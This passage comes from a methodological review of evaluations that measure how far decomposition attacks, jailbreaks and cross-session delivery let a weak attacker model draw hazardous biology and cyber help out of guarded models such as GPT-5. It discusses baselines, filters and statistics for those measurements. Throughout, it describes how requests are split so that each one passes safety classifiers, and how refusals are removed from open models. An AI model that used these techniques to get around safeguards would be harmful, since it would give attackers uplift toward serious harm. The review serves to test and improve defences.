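The main result, a 26-point uplift, is still clearly above zero with the wider margins. When both conditions use the same questions, its standard error is roughly 6 to 9 points. The error is at the low end if the attack correctly answers every question that the weak model would have got right without it, and higher if it misses some of them. But the strongest decomposition attack on GPT-5 beat the earlier version by only about 5 points, which is fewer than three questions. BSD is therefore large enough to detect a big uplift but too small to rank attacks or safeguards that perform similarly.

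Reducing the standard error to 2 points at a score of 50% would take 625 questions. At a yield of 50 questions from 4,800 candidates, the pipeline would need 60,000 candidates. Even that may not be enough, because many questions would come from the same WMDP originals and cover the same topics. A model that answers one question correctly would often answer related ones correctly too, so 625 related questions would give a less precise estimate than 625 independent ones.

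Changing the answer format to make guessing harder would take less work. Because guessing earns 25%, a standard error of 7 points in the score becomes more than 9 points in the estimated share of answers the attacker knows. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter format for three biology tests, including one on virology. The model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. If a question had five statements and any combination could be right, random selection would succeed only about 3% of the time.

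The same report also covers tasks with free-form answers, for which a separate model classifies whether each response is a refusal, regardless of correctness. BSD could use this check to separate refusals from wrong answers.

### The check across ten models

Brown and colleagues tested whether their questions measure biological ability or just something that weak models happen to get wrong. They collected the scores of ten models with low refusal rates on several sets of biology questions, including WMDP, LAB-Bench (which covers practical research tasks such as understanding laboratory protocols) and the biology part of the general-knowledge test MMLU. They then extracted the first principal component of the scores, the single weighted combination that accounts for most of the variation among models, and used it as a measure of general ability in biology.

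The rank correlation between the models' order on this measure and their order on each benchmark was 0.94 for BSD and 0.11 for WMDP, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. With ten models, swapping first with second, third with fourth and so on would give 0.94. A separate analysis also placed BSD close to the LAB-Bench research tasks and far from WMDP.

This correlation is good evidence that the BSD questions are not mostly noise, because models that are better at biology would not score higher if the answer keys were largely arbitrary. It is weaker evidence that each key is correct. Strong models wrote the keys, so a strong model that makes the same mistakes gets credit for them, which also raises the correlation. The difficulty filter may raise it too, by removing questions that the weaker models can answer.

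WMDP could still be related to biology despite its low rank correlation. Once most capable models do well on a test, small and partly random differences decide their order, which lowers the correlation. Ten models is also a small sample. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.76 to 0.99 for BSD and from about −0.6 to 0.7 for WMDP. BSD very probably tracks ability better, but the WMDP figure alone is weak evidence of how well WMDP tracks it.

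The check also had to use models that rarely refuse, because a refusal would have hidden whether a model could answer the question. It therefore supports the claim that BSD's questions are hard and answerable, but has no bearing on whether guarded models refuse them for good reasons. It also doesn't show that someone with the right answers could do more harm, since a biology question can be difficult and still have no practical use to an attacker.

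### Who can see the questions

Because the questions are hazardous by design, Brown and colleagues have not fully released them. Their public code repository, *bsd-misuse*, contains the attacks and defences, but anyone who wants the dataset has to apply. Applicants must describe their research purpose, background, institution and data security, and promise not to redistribute the questions or anything derived from them.

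These restrictions are reasonable, and they also help keep the questions out of training data. Questions that circulate freely tend to end up there, and a high score may then reflect memory rather than ability. But the restrictions also make replication harder. Outsiders can look for wrong answer keys or alarming wording only if the researchers whose work they want to check approve their request. If they find errors, the ban on sharing derived material seems to prevent them from publishing a corrected set.

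Running the pipeline again would not require permission, but it would produce different questions. The models in the filters also change, as the shifts in BioTIER's refusal rates show, and companies eventually withdraw them. If a new team found a smaller uplift, it would not know whether the first result was wrong or its own fifty questions were easier.

Other benchmarks have partial solutions. Marshall and colleagues also share their prompts only on request, with organisations that have a record in AI safety research, but they publish results for new models on a public tracker and keep a held-out set of prompts. If a model does much better on the prompts that developers have seen than on the held-out ones, it was probably trained on them.

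*RefusalBench* (2026) keeps 15 of its most dangerous prompts private but publishes a hash of each, a short code calculated from the exact text. Changing a single character changes the code, and nobody can feasibly recover the prompt from it. A researcher who later receives the prompts through an approved channel can use the hashes to confirm that they match the ones in the published experiment. Someone outside the original team still has to read the prompts to judge their quality, which the hashes do not show.

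BSD could add hashes with almost no effort. It could also publish each model's result on each question, identifying the questions by neutral numbers instead of their text. Other researchers could then calculate the uncertainty and check whether the uplift came from the whole set or a few questions.

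## Checking that open-weight models cannot already do the tasks

If the baseline model is weaker than the ones attackers can download for free, the measured uplift will include help they could have gotten from those free models.

In BSD, an attacker using Qwen2.5-7B scored 50.6% by splitting up questions for GPT-5. Qwen2.5-72B, a larger open-weight model from the same family, scored 68% on the same question set without help. The attacker would have gained more by downloading the larger model than by getting around GPT-5's refusals.

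### What the difficulty filter lets through

BSD's difficulty filter kept a question if Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B got it wrong in at least four of five runs. Brown and colleagues do not say how they divided the runs between the two models, so the calculation here treats the filter as five runs of one model.

Suppose the model has a probability p of answering a question correctly on each run. The question passes if the model gets it right at most once, which has a probability of

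(1 − p)⁵ + 5p(1 − p)⁴.

| How often the model is right | Chance that the question passes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 92% |
| 25% (guessing among four options) | 63% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 75% | 2% |
| 90% | under 0.1% |

A question that the model gets right half the time therefore has a 19% chance of passing as "too hard". These passes can make up a large share of the final set because the filter rejected about 96% of the 1,227 questions that reached it. If the weak model had a 50% chance of answering 100 of those questions correctly, about 19 would pass and make up more than a third of the final fifty. If each of the two models had its own five runs and both had to fail, only about 4 would pass, assuming both models had a 50% chance on each question.

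The runs used to filter the questions also make a bad baseline. The filter kept only questions that the weak model answered correctly at most once in five runs, so the model's score on the kept questions in those runs can't exceed 20%. If the model guessed on every question, its expected score would be 12.5% on those runs but 25% on new ones. Subtracting 12.5% from 50.6% would give an uplift of 38 points instead of 26, and the extra points would come entirely from how the evaluator picked the questions.

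Questions that the weak model gets right half the time make the error larger. If the final fifty questions included 19 of these and the model guessed on the other 31, it would score about 14% on the runs used for filtering and 34.5% on new ones. The evaluator has to run the weak model again after choosing the questions and use only the new score.

BSD's results fit this pattern. When Qwen2.5-7B carried out the whole attack procedure alone, its lowest score was 27.6%, well above the filter's limit of 20%. The extra steps may explain some of the increase, but a baseline taken from the filter would have been too low.

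New runs don't solve the problem if the model makes the same mistakes every time, because its score can stay below the 25% that an equally weak model would get by guessing. Evaluators can check for this by also testing a weak model that wasn't used in the filtering.

More runs would make the filter more reliable if the limit on correct answers also rises. With many runs and a limit of 20%, a model that guesses would usually get too many right, so the filter would mostly keep questions with a tempting wrong option or a wrong answer key. With 40 runs and a limit of 14 correct answers, the filter would keep about 95% of the questions on which the model guesses, but only 4% of those it gets right half the time. Filtering 1,227 questions this way would take about 49,000 short runs, which is practical with a model as small as Qwen2.5-7B.

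### Larger open models on the same questions

Brown and colleagues repeated the attack with four much larger open-weight models in place of Qwen2.5-7B. The attacker split each question into six parts and sent them to GPT-5 or Google's Gemini 2.5. In the table, Kimi K2's score without help is its score with Gemini minus the reported uplift.

| Attacker's own model | Alone | With GPT-5 | Uplift, in points | With Gemini 2.5 | Uplift, in points |
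|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 34% | 71% | 37 | 81% | 47 |
| Kimi K2 | about 50% | 76% | about 26 | 83% | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 10 | 88% | 20 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 0 | 85% | 12 |

Qwen3-235B scored 73% both with and without GPT-5. The reported margin is 6 points either way, so a small gain or loss is possible. Brown and colleagues also spent less time tuning the attack for these models and expect it could do better.

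GPT-5 may have helped on some questions even if the net uplift was zero, because splitting up a question can also introduce errors. If the attack got five questions wrong that Qwen3-235B would have answered correctly alone, and got five others right that it would have missed, the two effects would cancel out. In that case, an attacker who consulted GPT-5 only when their own model was unsure could gain up to 10 points. Publishing results for each question would show whether this happened.

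Gemini 2.5 raised Qwen3-235B's score by 12 points. But Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65% on BSD questions when asked directly, so it probably would have given much of this help even if the requests had not been disguised.

BSD's answer key was set by agreement among three models, and an attacker could also have downloaded two of them, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3. Both scored 100% by definition on the runs that set the key. The questions are therefore not hard for open models in general, though they are hard for small ones.

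These models would do somewhat worse on new runs, for the same reason that Qwen2.5-7B does somewhat better. When the pipeline used the 235B version of Qwen3, its score fell from 100% to 73%.

The small baseline, Qwen2.5-7B, still makes it easy to see whether the answers obtained from GPT-5 contain useful information, because it has so little knowledge of its own. But a company deciding whether its safeguards are good enough needs to know whether its model gives attackers more help than they could get for free, and testing that requires the larger open-weight models.

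A model with 235 billion parameters needs expensive hardware, but an attacker can rent it. Even someone limited to a home computer has better options than a small model from 2024. An August 2025 entry in *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

### Refusals and poor prompting

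Llama-3.1-405B is one of the largest models in the table, but it has the lowest score on its own and the largest uplift. Brown and colleagues attribute its low score, and Kimi K2's, to refusals.

Llama's own safeguards could account for most of the 37-point uplift attributed to GPT-5. Suppose Llama refused half the questions, a rate invented for this example, and answered 68% of the rest correctly. It would score 34%. With its refusals removed, it might score 68% on the whole set, and GPT-5's contribution would shrink from 37 points to 3.

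The procedure itself could also cause some of the increase. In its last step, Llama receives the original question together with answers to smaller ones, and it may refuse less often in that format regardless of what the answers contain. An evaluator could test this by running the same procedure with Llama answering the smaller questions itself. Brown and colleagues report this control only for Qwen2.5-7B.

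The threat model assumes that the attacker has removed the weak model's refusals, so the baseline should use a weak model without them. Removing refusals takes some care, because heavy training on a narrow set of examples can reduce a model's general ability. To check for this, the evaluator should give the original and modified versions the same harmless biology questions. If the modified version does worse, the baseline will still be too low.

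Government evaluators also leave refusals in place. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI ran its capability tests only with the model's own refusals active. The refusals probably made little difference to the exploit-development scores, since GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten such tasks that CAISI checked, but they could matter much more in biology.

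Prompting affects the baseline too. CAISI found GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without an answer format that Z.ai recommends. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to make sure its setup was not lowering the model's scores. An evaluator who spends weeks improving an attack on the guarded model and an hour on the baseline will probably overstate the uplift.

The computing budget can matter even more than the prompt. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures how long a hacking task can be, in hours of expert work, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. For GPT-5.3 Codex, that length rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers reran its failed tasks with a limit of 10 million tokens. The second attempt may account for part of the rise, but a larger budget also allows more attempts. A baseline with one short attempt per task would therefore be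 a poor match for an attack with a large budget.

### How far open models trail closed ones

BSD's threat model depends on open-weight models being weaker than the best proprietary ones. They still are, but the gap is small. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the frontier since January by an average of four months, or 8 points, on an index that combines many benchmarks.

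Epoch AI got the four-month figure by taking the best open model available on each day and finding the most recent leading model it had plausibly matched. An open model counted as a match if it outscored the leading model in at least 5% of resampled versions of the benchmark data, which is a lenient test. Requiring a higher score outright would lengthen the lag to six months.

Epoch AI thinks the true gap may be larger, partly because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and partly because companies don't always release their best models. The first reason matters for misuse uplift, since BSD's questions are also private. The second matters less, because attackers can't send requests to an unreleased model.

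The same index shows how unusual BSD's weak attacker was. Mixtral-8x22B, the larger of the two models in the difficulty filter, scores 121.2, and GPT-5 scores 150.0. That 29-point gap is more than three times the 8-point gap that an attacker with the best open model faced in early 2026. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released with open weights in April 2026, scores 151.6, so an open model had reached about the same overall level as GPT-5 within nine months of GPT-5's release.

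Estimates for computer security are similar. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, puts recent open models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

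AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer network tests. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few retries were enough to get past the refusal.

The lag could still grow. GLM-5.2 caught up with models from February 2026, but after that month two closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on its cyber index. The two organisations use different tests, so the later figure does not show that the gap has widened since July.

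An average lag also hides large differences between tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, a Moonshot model that came out a month after GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, which measures progress towards a working exploit for known browser flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, according to TechInformed. But Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code, in any of the 41 tasks. The strongest closed models, tested without the public versions' safeguards, achieved it in 20 tasks on average.

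A guarded model could therefore still provide a lot of uplift on tasks that require the final stage, and much less on tasks that stop earlier. To find this out, the evaluator has to run open models on the test tasks, because knowing that they are about six months behind is not enough.

### Biology and chemistry

There is less public evidence about the newest open models in biology, the subject of BSD's main results. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a set of sensitive biology questions, and the model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models it was compared with. But the test measures only compliance and detail, so a long, confident wrong answer could score well. Setting a baseline for uplift requires knowing what share of the answers are correct.

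General science tests offer some indirect evidence. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2 and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. On olympiad problems in the same three subjects, the scores were 74.5% and 79.0%. Both gaps are small enough that chance could explain part of them. But neither test is about hazardous knowledge, and a model could be good at general biology while knowing much less about dangerous topics.

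AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that leading models outperform experts with doctorates on open-ended questions, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting in chemistry and biology. It also cites outside data that put open models four to eight months behind overall. If the lag in these fields is similar, open models will soon reach the same level, or already have. This is an inference from averages, so running BSD's fifty questions on GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 with refusals removed would be more informative, and it would take little effort for anyone with access to the dataset.

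### How quickly a question set expires

Suppose an evaluator writes questions that only the newest closed models can answer. If open models are four to seven months behind, they will be able to answer many of those questions once that time has passed. If the evaluator needs two months to build the test and two more to run and publish it, at most three months remain before the baseline is out of date, and academic review alone can take longer than that.

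An old result stays true of the baseline it used, but readers may take BSD's 26 points as a fact about GPT-5 alone.

Dropping the questions that a newer open model can answer works badly with a small set. Qwen3-235B scores 73% on BSD, so only about 13 of the 50 questions would remain. At a score of 50%, the standard error on 13 questions is about 14 percentage points. A larger share of the remaining questions would also have wrong answer keys, as with BSD's original filter. Evaluators need a supply of new questions as well as a stricter filter.

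### Measuring the baseline again

A re-baselining procedure repeats the weak-model condition with whatever attackers can obtain now. It has seven steps.

1. Try several of the best current open models on harmless tasks in the same field. A single ranking is a poor guide: DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on AISI's short tasks, but in the simulated network it fell below a closed model seven months older that was not at the frontier even then. The highest of several scores is usually partly luck, so choose the model on one group of tasks and measure its baseline on another. CAISI takes the same precaution when it picks the strongest of 31 attacks.

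2. Remove the chosen model's refusals and check that it hasn't lost ability. Report how many refusals remain.

3. Use the developer's recommended settings and reproduce at least one published score. Then spend about as much effort on improving the baseline as on improving the attack.

4. Allow the same tools and web search with and without the guarded model. On multiple-choice questions, search could raise the baseline considerably.

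5. Match the budgets, and state whether they are equal in tokens or in money. At the prices AISI used, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with the open model for the price of one with the closed model, and a baseline with equal tokens would miss that advantage.

6. Score the baseline on new runs, including some by a model that had no part in choosing the questions. Also run the full attack procedure with the open model in the guarded model's place, so that extra steps do not count as uplift.

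7. Publish the date and the exact model versions with the result, and repeat the measurement when a clearly better open model appears.

The evaluator should also decide in advance when to stop using the questions. Suppose a new open model scores within 15 points of the unguarded version of the model under test. A safeguard that blocks half the available uplift would then differ from one that blocks nothing by only 7 or 8 points. With fifty questions, that difference is about one standard error, so the test could no longer tell the two safeguards apart.

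## Producing and validating multi-request test attacks

The other half of an uplift score is r_attack, the rate at which the attacker completes the tasks with the guarded model's help. A test attack may fail because the safeguard stopped it or because the evaluator built a poor attack. If it succeeds, the attacker may have gotten the missing knowledge from the guarded model or from somewhere else in the test.

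An evaluator therefore has to show that a multi-request attack meets four requirements. Each request should pass the safeguard on its own, without revealing the goal. The answers together should achieve the goal. The attacker should have the same query budget as in the comparison conditions. The attacker should also split the task and combine the answers using only what the threat model allows.

### Whether each request passes alone

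The simplest check is to count how many of the smaller requests the guarded model answers. Brown and colleagues report in BSD that Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0% of these requests and GPT-5 answered 48.3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 3% of the original questions.

That is a large improvement for the attacker, but more than half of the requests still failed. If refusals were independent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would answer all six parts of a six-part question only about 0.5% of the time. BSD's attacks therefore usually have to work with incomplete answers, and an attacker who was better at splitting questions would probably score higher. The company could also notice each refusal.

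In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) checked this condition without relying on the model under attack. Their benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, which are models that can operate software such as databases and messaging systems. They ran three published safety classifiers, none of which was used to build the benchmark, on each piece of these tasks without the overall task or the neighbouring pieces. The classifiers labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of the pieces harmless. Human labels agreed with each classifier on at least 94% of a random sample of 150 pieces.

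The pass rate can be high per request but lower per task. DecompBench tasks have six pieces on average, so if 3% of pieces were flagged independently, about 17% of tasks would contain at least one flagged piece. Six of the seven agents themselves refused 88.3% to 96.4% of tasks given whole, and refused at least one piece in 5.5% to 16.6% of tasks given in pieces. Evaluators should report pass rates both per request and per task, because one refused piece can be enough to stop an attack.

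But some refusals withhold only part of the answer. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) split 600 harmful goals into five questions each and put the questions to eight models. Full refusals made up 3.2% of the responses and partial refusals 7.2%. GPT-5.2 fully refused less than 2% of the time but partially refused 19% of the time. A partial refusal can still contain what the attacker needs, so an evaluator who counts partial refusals as blocks will overrate the safeguard.

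The models in these two later experiments let through far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in BSD. The subject probably explains part of the difference, since BSD's questions are about hazardous biology and the other two experiments cover a mix of harms. BSD also uses a small model to write the requests.

### Whether the answers add up to the goal

Meeting either of the first two conditions makes the other harder to meet. A request can be so innocuous that the answer no longer helps, and a test that checks only for refusals will still count that request as a success.

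BSD avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions, so the weak model's answer either matches the answer key or doesn't. Tasks that involve actions need a different check, and FragBench, the catalogue of 24 cyber campaigns, includes one of the more demanding checks.

Mehta and colleagues built FragBench from incident reports by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several other organisations. They recreated the parts of each campaign that they could readily describe to a single agent, and used a language model to divide each campaign into 4 to 16 fragments. A second author compared the result with the original report to check that the scenario was similar, the division made sense and the fragments connected properly. The researchers then made 100 variations of each campaign, giving 25,400 fragments in total.

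One model used software tools to carry out the fragments in a sandbox, an isolated network with mock targets. Another model, the checker, received the original goal, the fragments in order and a log of the first model's actions. It accepted a set of fragments only if each one had worked as intended and the results together achieved the goal.

Success in the sandbox is better evidence than a judge's opinion that some text looks dangerous, since a convincing plan can fail because one step never produced the file the next step needs. But the checker is still a language model, and a mock target does not defend itself. Success shows that the steps work together, but a real network might still have stopped the attack.

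When a set of fragments failed, Mehta and colleagues read the log, corrected the faulty fragment by hand and ran the set again. They kept only fragments that a single-request safety judge had accepted. Every released attack therefore evades that judge and works in the sandbox. FragBench is useful for testing defences that analyse many requests together, but it can't measure how often an attacker's first attempt would work, or how often an attack would succeed without a researcher's repairs.

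Kothamasu and colleagues instead inspected the software after the agent had finished. About 75% of their checks use fixed rules, such as whether a particular database row exists. The rest depend at least partly on GPT-4o's judgement, which agreed with a human label 91% of the time in a sample of 150. An attack succeeds only if it passes every check for the task. For six of the seven agents, dividing the tasks raised the success rate from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. The seventh agent was a smaller open-weight model that refused much less often before the tasks were divided, and its success rate rose from 15.7% to 32.0%.

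Most of the divided attacks that failed did so because the agent made a mistake. Refusals accounted for between 2.8% and 32.1% of the failures, depending on the agent. An evaluator who credited the safeguards with every failure would greatly overestimate them, and much of that apparent protection would disappear with the next, more competent model.

Generated attacks can also depart from the plan. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) generated its main set of 1,165 records from existing lists of smaller requests. The records show agents working through divided tasks, about half of them harmful. Each harmful list marks the request at which the goal becomes achievable, but the model that generated the records could see the goal and sometimes acted on it before that point. An evaluator who relied on the marked request would then think that a monitor had detected the attack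 unusually early, even though the harm was already visible.

The researchers corrected for this by relabelling each record according to where evidence of harm first appears. Their rater also found no concretely harmful action in 34 of the 582 records that were supposed to be harmful (about 6%), so allowing those 34 would not be a safeguard failure.

### What the attacker may use

If the model that combines the answers can solve the question on its own, a correct result shows little about the guarded model. Brown and colleagues therefore use Qwen2.5-7B, which scores only slightly above chance on BSD questions, both to split the question and to combine the answers.

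For the newer version of their attack, they first trained the splitting model on 700 examples that o3-mini wrote for harmless general-knowledge questions. This fits the threat model, because an attacker could also ask a guarded model for harmless examples. But the evaluator has to check that the training improved only the splitting and did not teach the weak model to answer the questions itself.

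The splitting step can also give the attacker expertise they wouldn't otherwise have. Someone who doesn't understand a task may not know which pieces to ask for, so an expert who writes the list has already solved part of the problem for them. A test with expert-written pieces is a reasonable model of a skilled attacker, but it may greatly overstate what a novice could do. DecompBench has a milder version of this problem because GPT-4o divided its tasks, so the attacker had a capable model's help before the attack began.

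One remedy is to keep the splitting and combining the same and change only the model that answers. Liao and colleagues used one 14-billion-parameter model with its refusals removed for both steps. Four other models then judged which of two combined results would give more practical help towards the harmful goal. Within two families of open-weight models, larger answering models tended to produce more harmful results. This difference can't come from the combining model, which was the same each time. However, these comparisons only rank the results, and the better of two may still be wrong. They also don't show how much the 14-billion-parameter model could have done alone.

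Query budgets are hard to match. To fit BSD's limit of twelve calls per question, Brown and colleagues reduced one jailbreak to two rounds of six prompts and another to three rounds of four. But they gave the multi-turn jailbreak up to six rounds and six tries, and it is not clear how that comes to twelve calls.

Even twelve calls each is only a rough match, because a short factual question costs less than a long jailbreak prompt and the limit excludes the computation used by the attacker's own model. Reporting tokens and cost alongside the number of calls would show how much these differences matter.

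### Decomposition against single-conversation attacks

Brown and colleagues compared two versions of decomposition with four jailbreaks meant to get the answer within a single conversation. The table gives misuse rates on the fifty biology questions and includes only the best of the four jailbreaks for each model.

| Guarded model | Direct request | Best single-conversation attack | Decomposition, earlier version | Decomposition, newer version |
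|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 52.8% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% | 81.2% |

The newer version led by 32 percentage points against GPT-5, 12 against o3 and 3 against GPT-4o, but trailed by 1 to 7 points against the other four models. Brown and colleagues also claim the best result on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but in their own figures a jailbreak scored 0.7 points higher, which is effectively a tie.

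They argue that decomposition helps most against the safest models, because those refuse the most direct requests. GPT-5 fits this account, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet doesn't. Claude refused nearly as many direct requests as GPT-5, yet a jailbreak worked on it just as well as decomposition, whereas no jailbreak scored above 19% against GPT-5. Decomposition's advantage seems to depend on how well a model resists jailbreaks, which can't be judged from how often it refuses direct requests.

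The raw scores also favour decomposition, because only decomposition's scores include the weak model's guesses. If every miss by the best jailbreak on o3 was a refusal, guessing on those questions would raise its score from 56.7% to 67.5%, almost equal to decomposition's 68.8%. For GPT-5, the same correction would cut decomposition's lead from 32 points to about 12, or six questions out of fifty. These are the largest possible corrections, because they assume that every miss was a refusal, and some were probably wrong answers.

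Picking the best of four jailbreaks after seeing the results gives jailbreaks a small advantage in the comparison. An attacker could make the same choice, but only after some trial and error. The comparison is good evidence that decomposition can work where jailbreaks fail, but weak evidence that it is generally the better attack.

### Two controls

Splitting a question also gives the attacker more steps, and models often do better with more steps. The improvement over direct requests might therefore have had little to do with refusals or the guarded model's knowledge. Brown and colleagues ran a control for each possibility.

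Accuracy on the BSD questions improved as the researchers split each question into more parts. In their first test of whether the extra steps were enough to explain this gain, they split WMDP questions, which guarded models answer when asked directly. If extra steps were enough, accuracy should have risen on these questions too, but it fell.

WMDP is easy for strong models, so splitting its questions could raise scores only a little but could lower them a lot. The o3-mini results provide some evidence on harder questions, because that model routinely answers the harder ones in BSD. It scored 78% when asked directly and 81% to 82% with decomposition. Splitting may therefore help a little on hard questions, but not nearly enough to explain the jump from 1% to 51% on GPT-5.

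The other control used no strong model. Qwen2.5-7B did every step and scored little better than guessing. Training the splitting model made no real difference, with scores of 29.6% to 32.4% with the training and 27.6% to 33.2% without it. The training had apparently improved the questions without adding to the weak model's knowledge of biology.

Jones and colleagues used a similar control in their 2024 insecure-code experiment. Mixtral 8x7B succeeded 25% of the time in one attempt, but only 16% when it handled every piece of the divided task itself. The combined evidence is fairly strong that the gain comes from the guarded model. An evaluator could test this further by giving the weak model GPT-5's answers to unrelated questions. If the score stayed near 50%, something other than the content of the answers would be responsible.

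### One message, one conversation or separate sessions

BSD's attacks differ in both their wording and how the attacker delivers the requests. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) kept the pieces of each task the same and changed only the delivery. They sent the pieces all in one message, one after another in the same conversation, or each in a new session that received only the earlier outputs it needed.

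The experiment covered nine models and two tasks, one about phishing and one about an incendiary device. It ran each combination of model, task and delivery method 20 times, for 1,080 runs in all. On average, the attack succeeded in 18.7% of runs with one message, 26% with one conversation and 37.4% with separate sessions.

These percentages depend on partial-credit rubrics. The phishing rubric has eight items and the other has six. Each item is worth one point for a component that the judge can verify separately, and a run succeeds if it earns at least half the points. Isak and Dressman argue that an all-or-nothing test would treat an attacker who had most of the components the same as one who had none. That is a fair reason to record partial progress, but half the components may be useless without the rest. Isak and Dressman also acknowledge that the 50% threshold and the equal weights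 are conventions, and that other choices would change the figures.

Another flaw is that two items in the phishing rubric reward the absence of certain wording, so a run can earn them by producing nothing. GPT-5.6 Sol earned each of these points in 21.7% of its phishing runs, even though it never produced either of the components that could have contained the wording. These two points, out of a possible eight, take a run halfway to the success threshold. A rubric should award such points only when the component exists.

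Success might have been lower in a single message because a long list of jobs is harder to complete. To check this, Isak and Dressman had a language model sort the failed runs into refusals and lost context, where a failed step left later ones without what they needed. Refusals made up a smaller share of the failures as the pieces moved from one message to separate sessions. This supports their view that the safeguards were less able to recognise the goal once the pieces were separated.

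The sorting rule weakens the evidence somewhat because it counted anything short of a clear refusal as lost context. It would have misclassified a vague or incomplete answer that a model gave for safety reasons without saying so. If models gave such answers more often in separate sessions, the fall in refusals would look larger than it was.

Separate sessions helped against some models but not others. Isak and Dressman name Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 as exceptions, with little or no rise in success. They suggest that these models balance capability and safety differently, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol must be another exception, since it earned no points on the incendiary-device task and could never have reached the threshold on phishing.

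The reported 95% confidence intervals for the three delivery methods do not overlap. But the 360 runs behind each figure cover only two tasks, and repeating a task twenty times gives little information about other tasks. The methods may also have differed in effort. When the pieces were sent in separate sessions, a simulated user kept talking to the model until each piece was finished, whereas the first method put everything into one message.

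The larger omission is a weak-model baseline. Isak and Dressman describe their rubric as a measure of uplift, but it measures how much of the task the attacker completed, including any part the attacker's own model could have done. Open-weight models can presumably write a web page and an email, so the uplift on the phishing task might be close to zero. The experiment is good evidence that delivery matters, but its 37.4% can't be compared with BSD's 26-point uplift.

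DecompBench comes closer to having a baseline. Kothamasu and colleagues gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model with its refusals removed. The model didn't refuse any of them but couldn't complete any either, so the whole tasks are clearly too hard for it. However, they did not test it on the individual pieces of the divided tasks, which are easier. To attribute the attack's success to the stronger agents, they would also have to show that the small model fails on the pieces.

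### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

In all these experiments, the researchers stopped developing their attacks at some point, whereas a real attacker can keep improving them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which evaluators should test a defence against the strongest possible attacker, who adapts to it and has no artificial limit on computing power. Its researchers fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences with adaptive attacks.

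Later work has found the same pattern. According to *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), defences that looked robust against a fixed set of attacks have repeatedly failed once the attacker optimised against them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) covers a related problem, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. There too, a defence could do well against fixed attacks but fail against adaptive ones.

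There are good reasons to expect the same for decomposition. Jones and colleagues called their results a lower bound because an attacker could train the weak model to make better use of the strong one. Mehta and colleagues divided each campaign in advance because that was easier to verify, but they expect a real attacker to decide how to split the work along the way. Isak and Dressman kept every piece within one family of models, and think an attacker who could choose among different companies' models would probably do better.

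BSD's limit of twelve calls is an artificial restriction of the kind the stricter standard rules out. The limit makes sense for comparing methods, because otherwise the attack with the most attempts might win. But to judge whether a safeguard is good enough, the evaluator needs to know what happens at 50 or 500 calls. Publishing the misuse rate at several call limits would serve both purposes.

A fixed set can also overstate the danger. Its builders may have an expert's list of pieces, an execution log or an answer key that a real attacker may not have. An evaluator who keeps adjusting an attack until it scores well on fifty questions has also fitted it to those questions. The evaluator should test the final version on new ones. Brown and colleagues reduced this risk by training their splitting model on harmless questions from a different source.

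Results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the choice of attack set can matter. In Isak and Dressman's experiment, no runs against it succeeded in any form of delivery. On DecompBench, Kothamasu and colleagues found that divided attacks on the same model succeeded at least 42.7% of the time. The two experiments used different tasks and different software around the model, with Isak and Dressman reaching it through GitHub Copilot. But a company that had run only the first test could easily have concluded that its safeguards stopped this kind of misuse.

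## Why refusal rates and attack success rates mislead

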